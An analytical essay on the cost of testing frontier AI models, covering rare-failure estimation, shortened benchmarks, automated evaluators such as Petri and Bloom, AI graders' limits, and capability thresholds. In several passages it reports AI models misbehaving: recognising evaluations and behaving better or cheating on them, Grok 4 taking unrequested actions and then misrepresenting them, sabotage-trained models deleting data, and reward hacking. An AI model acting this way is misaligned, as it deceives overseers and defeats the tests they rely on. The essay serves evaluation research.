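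Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report larger savings. Safety training changes how likely a model is to produce each word. Their method uses that change to make failures more common, measures the higher failure rate, and extrapolates back to the normal one. With up to about 1,000 graded runs and a scan of ungraded runs that takes little compute, it could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

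This method may be an important exception to the arithmetic above. Kaur wrote that the limits would change if someone found a method whose required effort rose more slowly than failures became rarer, and this one is a candidate. But it produces an estimate instead of an upper bound, and about one estimate in ten was off by more than a factor of three. Its results at the lowest rates come from versions of a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. An outside tester would also need the developer to supply word probabilities from before and after safety training.

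*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids extrapolation by shifting effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end in failure. To spot these answers, testers need to read the model's internal activity, which they usually can't do through an ordinary paid API.

An older approach, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), needs less access. It measures each query's chance of producing a bad answer and how fast the highest of these chances rises as the test gets larger. It then uses results from 1,000 queries to forecast the worst behaviour to expect among 100,000. The forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of queries, so testers still need trials that resemble real use.

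### How testers shorten a test

Most research on cheaper testing instead aims to predict a model's result on a long test from a short one. Many methods use item-response theory to pick the most informative questions. An answer is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. At 95%, the answer carries only about a fifth as much information, because the tester could have guessed the result.

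The reductions on question-and-answer tests were large. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks used the theory to cut MMLU, then a standard exam-style test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, according to Hugging Face. Researchers also got nearly the same ranking of models from HELM with 100 to 200 times less computing.

For agents, Hugging Face estimates savings of only 2 to 3.5 times. Agent tests have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, so there are fewer to remove, and the agent must still run each remaining task in full. The range comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which kept only the tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and barely changed the rankings.

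The filter needs results from about five to ten agents on the full test before it becomes useful. It also fails when a new model is much better than its predecessors, because tasks that were of medium difficulty for the old models may be easy for the new one. Testers then have to run the full test again.

Testers can also stop a run once its outcome is predictable. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained a program on past runs to recognise signs of success or failure, such as an agent repeating the same edit while the error message stays the same. Stopping runs early cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changed agents' scores by only one or two percentage points on average. But some strong agents lost more, with three set-ups that used Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 1.2 to 4.6 points lower on one version of the command-line test. This method is risky when testing for dangerous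 abilities, because it may stop a run just before the agent recovers.

If both reductions applied in full, the total would rise from 3.5-fold to about 4.7-fold. The actual total is probably lower, because the filter keeps the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

Tests that require training a model offer almost no savings. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each. OpenAI halved the cost of running PaperBench with a version that doesn't execute the agent's code and so doesn't check whether the agent reproduced a paper's results.

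Work from late 2026 found that some tests of AI agents can be shortened far more than others. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cuts OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, from 295 tasks to 50, and running time falls 6.6-fold. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reports that 15% of the tasks were enough to compare agents on one test, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers and concluded that no amount of shortening is safe for every test.

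Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) report the largest recent saving in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*. They looked for a good, affordable programming agent by dropping the weaker half of the candidates after each round of tests. They usually found one for 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate fully, although they assumed that the tester knew each task's cost in advance. This method helps a company choose between agents, but it doesn't help a tester who has one new model to evaluate.

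If effort is growing, a shorter test only postpones the problem, however large the saving, because it lowers the starting level $k$ and leaves the exponent $a$ unchanged. Effort growing tenfold a year would cancel a 3.5-fold saving in six and a half months and a 100-fold saving in two years.

### Why rankings survive and rare failures disappear

Preserving a ranking is much easier than measuring a rare failure. To rank two models, a tester only needs tasks on which they differ, and an error that lowers every score equally doesn't change the order. In Ndzomga's comparisons, the best short tests had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full tests. They predicted the actual scores less reliably, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest comparison but only 54% in the hardest.

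Rare failures often occur on tasks that models nearly always pass, and a filter for medium difficulty removes those tasks. Suppose a model gets one question in 1,000 wrong. A test with 14,000 questions would show about 14 wrong answers, but a version with 100 questions would show none about 90% of the time. If the short test's score were off by 2 percentage points, that error would be 20 times as large as the failure rate.

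Even a ranking needs a minimum number of tasks. If two agents are equally good, each task on which their results differ is like a coin toss. Six tosses in a row favour the same agent about 3% of the time, and five about 6%, so a tester needs at least six such tasks to get below the usual 5% threshold. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore put the smallest detectable gap at $6/n$ for a test with $n$ tasks, or 12.5 percentage points for 48 tasks. They looked at 35 cases in which a more expensive agent scored higher than the next cheaper one, and in 27 the difference could have been due to chance.

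### What repetition adds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran each agent once per task. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs per task would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. This would be a one-off increase, since the number of runs would stay at eight as models improve.

A single run can be misleading about a model's reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs of a task. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the eight-run figure would be less than 2%, so the agent must have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Single runs can also mislead in safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run misjudged a small model's usual response to about 7.5% of prompts, and that three runs reduced this to 5%.

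Repeating a task is a poor substitute for adding a different one. Nguyen and Fithian allow for correlation between one AI's runs on the same task. If that correlation were 0.5, eight runs of one task would provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent trials.

Testers therefore need many different tasks to measure high reliability. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, because 3/300 is 1%.

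The number of tasks in each band stays fixed as models improve, but testers need new bands for longer tasks. If each band has 300 tasks and covers a doubling in length, a tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 1,000 tasks. One human baseline for each of 300 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 9,600 hours and cost about $3 million at $310 an hour.

Kwa also noted that measuring a 99% horizon requires far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible to solve, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero. That standard is hard to meet, given that METR had to change or remove 40% of its original tasks in January.

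### Sharing results

Testers also waste money by repeating one another's work. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who all pay to run much the same tests, because each publishes only a final score. If four organisations each spent $40,000 on the same set of runs, they could instead pool the $160,000 to get four runs of every task.

To make this easier, the Every Eval Ever project has created a common format for evaluation records. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This is plausible for tests of agents, where those methods save little, but not for question-and-answer tests.

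Detailed records have other uses. Ndzomga could find the tasks of medium difficulty only because two leaderboards had published every agent's result on every task, and Shi and colleagues needed more than 21,000 past runs to train their program. Srinivasan and Menzies found from public records that some published costs were up to 11.7 times too high, mainly because of double counting.

Sharing results helps less with a new frontier model, because there are none to share until someone has tested it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out a similar limit on methods that choose each question based on the previous answers. These methods can cut the number of questions by up to 90%, but only if testers already know how difficult the questions are, and for a new safety test they often don't.

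## Can automated evaluators take over the work?

Shorter tests and shared results save more computing than expert time. The main hope for saving expert time is the automated evaluator, an AI system that writes tests, runs them or grades the results in place of people. If these systems improve as fast as the models they test, a team of the same size could oversee far more testing each year.

AI systems already do most of the work of running tests. They can also grade results well when the answers are easy to check. But if a grader is no better than the model it grades, it can replace at most half of the expert grades. People are still needed to write hard new tests.

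Anthropic argues that automation is becoming necessary because models now work in so many settings that researchers can't check every possible behaviour by hand, and because hand-made tests quickly go out of date. The chip industry's experience is a reason for caution, because its engineers still had to do the debugging when programs generated the tests.

### How an automated behavioural evaluation works

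Anthropic has released two open-source tools for testing how models tend to behave. Petri searches broadly for bad behaviour, while Bloom measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour.

A researcher using Bloom starts by describing the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and can add example conversations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four automated stages after that:

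1. An AI agent reads the description and writes an account of how the behaviour might appear and why it matters.
2. The agent invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each one specifies the situation, the user and the tools the tested model will have.
3. An agent plays the user and makes up the tools' responses while the tested model replies. The run ends when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
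4. An AI grader reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model showed the behaviour. Another AI grader then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more. Before starting a large batch, the researcher reads sample transcripts and adjusts the instructions until the scenarios test the right thing. Gupta and colleagues call this the most hands-on part of the process.

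In Petri, an AI auditor follows a short written brief for each scenario and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 briefs on each model with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three AI graders scored every transcript, so each model received 1,086 sets of scores. A person who needed 20 minutes to read and score each transcript would take about 120 hours to go through all 362 once.

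Bloom's first published results covered four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination, or 19,200 runs in all. Scoring those by hand at 20 minutes each would take 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to plan, refine and generate the tests. That counts their working time but not the money spent on computing.

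The third version of Petri includes Bloom and has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls a tool that others use to judge its models.

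### Writing the tests

Scenarios like these are among the easier tests to automate, because they only have to be realistic and give the model a chance to misbehave, and nobody has to know the answer to a difficult problem. Even so, people wrote and revised Petri's briefs. Anthropic's researchers spent most of that time thinking of possible behaviours and situations, then tried out drafts and read the transcripts to see what went wrong. Petri 2.0 added 70 briefs, and testers can reuse them all on many models, so the human effort per model falls with each model they test.

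Tests of what a model can do are harder to write, because each task has to be solvable but too hard for some current models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper bound on its abilities from the results. To do so, METR would have needed more hard tasks ready to use, and running or grading the 38 tasks faster would not have helped.

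METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations, part of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, directly tested whether AI could fill this gap. Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review reports that none of the designs was judged useful. It also reports that METR called newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with that verdict.

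Both could be true if the bar was a competent attempt rather than a design METR would use. The summary omits where METR set the bar and how many designs its researchers scored, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Most likely, models had become much better at designing evaluations but still couldn't take over the job.

Progress on this task is also hard to track, because software can't grade the designs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain difficult to establish.

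### Running the tests

Running tests is the most automated of the three jobs. Once someone has written the tasks and chosen the settings, software can start thousands of runs at once. AI agents can also simulate the user and the tools, so testers don't have to hire actors or build a working copy of a company's computer systems.

Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's simulated tests can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, such as changes to actual files. METR's capability tests instead use working tools, which its staff have to repair when they break.

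The results also depend on which AI system runs the test. In one of Bloom's trials, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become more and more upbeat during a conversation. The instructed model scored about 6 points higher than the normal one when other AI models played the user, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely showed the behaviour.

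A model may also realise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the briefs to be more realistic and added an AI check that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, Claude models typically said they were being tested 47% less often. The reduction was 22% with the rewritten briefs alone and 37% with the check alone. Anthropic had no firm evidence on how much the changes reduced awareness that models didn't express.

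The changes also made several models seem less likely to take drastic action without being asked. Researchers who read the transcripts found that this was probably because the opportunities for such action had become so subtle that some models missed them. From the scores alone, the models would have seemed better behaved.

### How well do AI graders agree with people?

To check Bloom's grader, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts exactly as the people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Gupta and colleagues had also used these two models' mistakes to refine the grading instructions, which probably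 raised both correlations.

Agreement was highest at the two ends of the scale, where the behaviour was either obvious or absent. That is good enough for finding serious cases. The few major disagreements often involved transcripts full of technical language or borderline behaviour.

AI graders have already found important failures. In the Petri 2.0 results, Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

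Judging expert work is harder. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether a complex mathematical solution is right or whether code works, because the grader may not be capable enough. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *JudgeBench* that testers need stronger graders as models' answers become more sophisticated. In another part of METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

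Human grading has drawbacks too, because it can be hard to repeat for each new model. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, human experts were the best judges of open-ended answers. But the same experts may not be available for the next model, and a new group would give somewhat different scores. Testers might have to repeat the whole study to compare the new model fairly with the old ones.

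### Why an AI grader saves so few expert grades

A natural compromise is to have an AI system grade everything and experts check a sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much expert grading this can save.

Suppose an AI grader passes 82% of a model's answers. Experts grade a random sample of the same answers, and in that sample the AI grader's pass rate is 8 percentage points lower than the experts'. The tester adds 8 points to the 82% and estimates that the model is right 90% of the time. Grading more answers by AI makes the 82% more precise, but the 8-point correction still depends on the experts' sample, so even an unlimited number of AI grades can't make up for a small expert sample.

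The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the AI grades and the correct ones. At best, the AI grades make each expert grade worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert grades. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the AI grader is right no more often than the model it is grading, $\rho^2$ can't be more than 0.5. The formula then gives at most 2, so the tester still needs at least half as many expert grades as before.

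The table shows why, using 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time and a grader that marks answers correctly 90% of the time.

| | AI grader passes it | AI grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Answer is wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Of the 180 answers that the grader fails, half are right, so a fail is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.39, so the tester could replace 1,000 expert grades with about 610, plus a very large number of AI grades. Each expert grade is then worth about 1.6 expert grades used alone.

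If the model improves and the grader doesn't, the grader saves less expert work. Suppose the next model is right 98% of the time. The same grader marks 116 of that model's 1,000 answers as wrong, but only 18 of them are. The tester needs about 880 expert grades instead of 610. The optimistic case therefore depends on graders improving along with the models.

Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were often smaller than the theoretical maximum. They used leading models of the time to grade answers on MMLU, an exam-style test, and on a test of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail grades, the value of an expert grade more than doubled only when the model being graded was much weaker than the graders (Llama 2 7B). Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on any particular model.

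Skipping the expert grades altogether can put models in the wrong order. For example, an AI grader's own answers might serve as the answer key for a test of yes-or-no questions. If two new models correctly answer every question the grader does, and each also correctly answers some that the grader gets wrong, the better model will disagree with the key more often and get the lower score.

### When AI graders can save more

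The limit of two applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The limit is higher if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of up to 20.

Automated evaluators can most clearly take over the work for code that a computer can run and proofs that a computer can check. A program can test in seconds whether a sorting routine works, however long it took to write, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. People still have to make sure that the tests cover what matters, or that the formal statement means what it should. Reward hacks are also still a problem for code.

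AI graders are also more useful on tests that models find hard. If the grader is right 90% of the time and the model being tested is right only half the time, each expert grade combined with AI grades gives as much information as about 2.8 expert grades alone. Using an AI grader therefore saves more expert grading on a new test than on one close to saturation.

Testers can also do better by having experts read the responses an automated grader flags instead of a random sample. Suppose 10 of a model's 10,000 responses are unsafe and the grader marks 99% of responses correctly. It will flag about 110 responses, of which about 10 are unsafe. An expert who reads only those 110, about 1% of the total, will probably find almost every failure but will learn nothing about any the grader missed.

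*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach, which builds the grader's rates of false passes and false fails into the estimate. This can help if testers have good information about those rates, but they may need to recheck them for each new model because a grader's bias can vary greatly between models.

### Do graders share the models' blind spots?

The arithmetic so far depends on experts being able to measure a grader's mistakes. The problem is harder if AI graders miss the same failures as the models they grade because both come from the same company or learned from similar data. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that models rate their own answers more highly than others' and prefer longer answers regardless of quality.

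A check of an AI grader's reliability can also miss a blind spot if the reference scores share it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared an AI grader's scores for code quality with reference scores for 54 sets of files. Human experts had scored only 15 of the sets. An AI model from the same family as the grader, adjusted to match those experts, had scored the other 39. If both models had overlooked the same kind of fault, their scores would have agreed and the grader would have looked reliable.

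One reply is to use graders from different developers. Petri 2.0 used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If three graders each miss 20% of failures and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of failures. But if half of each grader's misses are failures that no current AI model can recognise, all three will miss at least 10% of failures, and adding a fourth grader won't lower that minimum.

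The same condition limits a method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which combines several imperfect graders and needs no expert grades. The method allows for graders making more mistakes on the same difficult tasks, and otherwise assumes that their mistakes are independent. It worked well in simulations, but testers can't be sure that the assumption holds for a new model, which may fail in new ways.

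Spot checks by people don't need that assumption. If experts read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that the AI graders passed and find no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of the passed transcripts contain a failure the experts would recognise. But 1% may be too high for dangerous behaviour, and experts can also miss failures, particularly in transcripts of long technical tasks.

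Testers can also plant faults and see whether the evaluation finds them. Gupta and colleagues used instructions to give models ten quirks, and Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which may not have been a failure of the tool, because the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. By the same rule, an evaluation that caught all 30 planted faults would probably miss no more than about 10% of faults of that kind.

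A test with planted faults shows only whether an evaluator can catch faults of that kind. In a more demanding exercise, Anthropic asked a person working with an automated auditing agent to pick out the three models, in a group of five, that had been trained to sabotage work. These models deleted data or made unwanted changes to code, but their training hadn't taught them to hide it. Catching them would show that the audit works in basic cases. It would be much weaker evidence that the audit can catch a model that conceals what it is doing. Testers may also not think to plant the fault that the next model has.

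### Which jobs can stay at fixed human effort?

Automated evaluators can take over most of the work of running tests. Ten thousand runs take little more human time than a thousand, apart from repairs and the work of keeping tests realistic.

Grading effort can stay fixed where a computer can check the answer, and probably where the behaviour is as plain as Grok 4's deception. For expert work that only people can judge, the number of expert grades can stay the same, but each one may take longer. If the time to grade each result grows as fast as the time horizon, the 300 hours of reviewing per model in the earlier example become 3,000 a year later. An AI grader no better than the model it grades can reduce that to 1,500 hours at best, still five times the original figure.

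AI can also do some of the work of writing evaluations. With its help, a few researchers can generate new behavioural scenarios for each model in days, but nobody has shown that AI can write the hard capability tests METR lacked for Mythos 5. That could change quickly, given how far models moved towards METR's bar in a year. Clearer evidence that AI can write such tests would be an outside tester using an AI-designed evaluation to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

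## Does the answer depend on what the evaluation has to show?

The answer depends heavily on what the evaluation has to show. One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but ruling an ability out takes a serious attempt to get the model to succeed. Such attempts get longer and more expensive as models improve, while demonstrating an ability may not take more effort.

### What a success can show

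On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published a clear example of a demonstration that took little effort. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

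OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so all 12 cost roughly $2,000. The fastest cost $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A single $50 run was enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra had the ability. The other 11 showed that it was reliable, since 12 successes in 12 runs make it likely that its true success rate on this network is above 78%.

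AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released model, or whether the model could beat an alert security team.

### What it takes to rule an ability out

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. If it also had 12 runs and failed them all, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 22%. That isn't very reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 5% of runs has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 runs, which would cost about $3,400 at $168 each.

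Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 299 failed runs, or about $50,000 at the same price. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a failing agent often keeps going until it reaches its token budget.

Even 299 failures would cover only one network, one set of tools and one budget. A model can do a task if any set-up works, so showing that it can't would mean ruling out every set-up, and testers can't try them all. Kapoor and colleagues make a related distinction between average and best-case performance. Testers need large samples to measure an average. To find the best a model can do, they need to give it ample resources and remove obstacles unrelated to its ability, which is practical for a few runs but not for hundreds.

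Failing one test is weak evidence that a model will fail another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another tester, Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. Yet the model broke into Zero Energy, a hardened company network, in every completed run. Someone who saw only Irregular's results might have expected such a network to be too difficult for it. The two tests measure different skills, so both results can be right.

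A finding that a model can't do something can also go out of date. People keep building better tools for a model after its release, and with them the same model may succeed where it used to fail. Testers have to leave a margin for this by also looking for signs that the model is close to succeeding.

### Why cost may peak near a danger threshold

Developers often tie their precautions to thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Testing takes the most effort when a model is close to a threshold. A model far below one takes little effort to test because it fails easy tasks, often after a few steps. Testing is also easy when a model is far above a threshold, as it was for GPT-6.2 Astra.

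Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a developer sets the line at a success rate of $L$ on a set of tasks, and the model's true rate is $p$. The usual 95% margin of error is as small as the gap between them when the number of independent runs is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{(p-L)^2}$$

Halving the distance to the line roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The table puts the line at 50% and uses GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

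| True success rate | Runs needed to tell which side of 50% it is on | Cost at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or 70% | 20 | $3,400 |
| 40% or 60% | 92 | $15,000 |
| 45% or 55% | 380 | $64,000 |
| 49% or 51% | 9,600 | $1.6 million |

Real thresholds are also vaguer than a success rate. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended "hardened" ones must be. These choices matter little for a weak model but can determine whether a model near the threshold is rated "Critical".

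OpenAI's last few models have crossed that line. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical". In August, while still testing Astra, it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November, and AISI said its own results supported that rating for both Astra models.

Anthropic came even closer to a threshold. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version, from which METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed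 the company's early warning threshold.

More measurement would hardly have settled this. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Distinguishing 1.97 from 2 would require an interval about 20 times narrower, and therefore about 400 times as much data, even if all the errors were random.

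It takes less effort to treat a model near the threshold as if it had crossed it. The developer then avoids the most demanding tests but may add safeguards the model doesn't need. This is a good trade when the safeguards impose little burden, but it is harder to justify when they would delay or restrict a useful model.

### Does the cost fall again past the line?

Once a model has clearly crossed a capability threshold, testers no longer need to argue about its ability and can turn to testing its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

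Testing safeguards has the same asymmetry, since one successful jailbreak shows that they can fail but no number of refusals shows that they can't. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who tried eight such jailbreaks would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, if the results were independent.

Failures take longer to find as safeguards improve. Testers would need two or three attempts on average to find one in GPT-5.6 Sol, about 12 in GPT-6 Astra and 1,000 in a model that refused 99.9% of requests. Automation can do some of this work. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier models, then ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra using its latest attacking systems.

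So the effort needed to test ability probably peaks near a threshold, but the total effort of evaluation may not fall afterwards. Developers also have more than one threshold. A model that has just crossed one may soon approach the next, in which case frontier developers will need close to the peak testing effort much of the time.

### When Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew its tests

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came awkwardly close to a threshold in early 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. But the model had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its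 staff.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A researcher who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, although the two estimates have very different implications for safety.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It didn't follow up in the same way with staff who had given the reassuring answer, so answers could only be corrected towards the reassuring one. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a "no".

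The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Staff were told in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "<1% chance". More respondents alone wouldn't have helped much, because a larger sample doesn't correct a shared bias or make a coarse answer more precise.

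METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on public use of the model rather than on the survey. The public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its evaluation wasn't adequate for the decision.

The survey also took little time: 16 hours if each person spent an hour on it, compared with the 3,200 hours needed to time people on 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Anthropic had run out of tests that could answer the question, but someone who tracked only the hours it spent might have concluded that evaluation was getting easier.

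### What can replace test scores?

One alternative is an uplift study like METR's November pilot, which measured how much faster people worked with a newer model. Such studies are slow, and one on biological weapons by the group AIxBio took months, long enough for a developer to release another model. They also measure only how much the model helped the participants, so a small effect among novices doesn't rule out a large one among experts.

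Forecasts are much faster, and they can cover events that no test could reproduce. METR tried forecasting in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. But informed people have recently been wrong about this subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

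That estimate came from a risk assessment by outsiders with inside access, which is the most informative of the three alternatives and demands the most from the developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

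Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 1,100 hours, roughly a third of the hours needed to time people on those 50 tasks. At the full cost of $350,000 per person per year that IFP used for the US centre, the assessment would have cost about $185,000, which is small next to the cost of a frontier model. These estimates leave out the time of Anthropic's staff.

This kind of work also doesn't have to grow with the number of models. METR (2025) planned to assess whole companies periodically instead of individual models, and its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Two assessments a year at each of four companies would occupy about four full-time people if each assessment took as long as the one at Anthropic.

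Calendar time is a bigger problem. At its current pace, the time horizon grows by about 60% in 11 weeks, so the models studied at the start may no longer be the strongest when the assessors publish.

More access didn't produce a precise answer either. METR's central estimate was a doubling, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its estimate from the test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that although Anthropic shared a great deal of internal data, METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

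Outsiders can check even less of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see, which they wouldn't have to do with a test score that anyone can reproduce.

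### Where the chip comparison breaks

Chip engineers also have to rule out faults, since a chip that works in one simulation may fail in another. But they can check the design against a specification that defines what counts as a fault, and they can sometimes prove that a single block has none. Nobody has a specification for everything a frontier model can do. A developer's thresholds cover a few abilities that it already considers dangerous, so testers still have to look for others.

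This limits what we can learn from the chip industry's record. Engineers were checking designs against a written description, and verification effort grew as chip size to a power of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The record doesn't show how effort would have grown if they had also needed to find every harmful thing a customer could do with the chip.

A chip also produces the same output from the same state and inputs, whether an engineer is testing it or a customer is using it. But Lawrence Chan told Axios that AI models increasingly notice evaluations and cheat on them.

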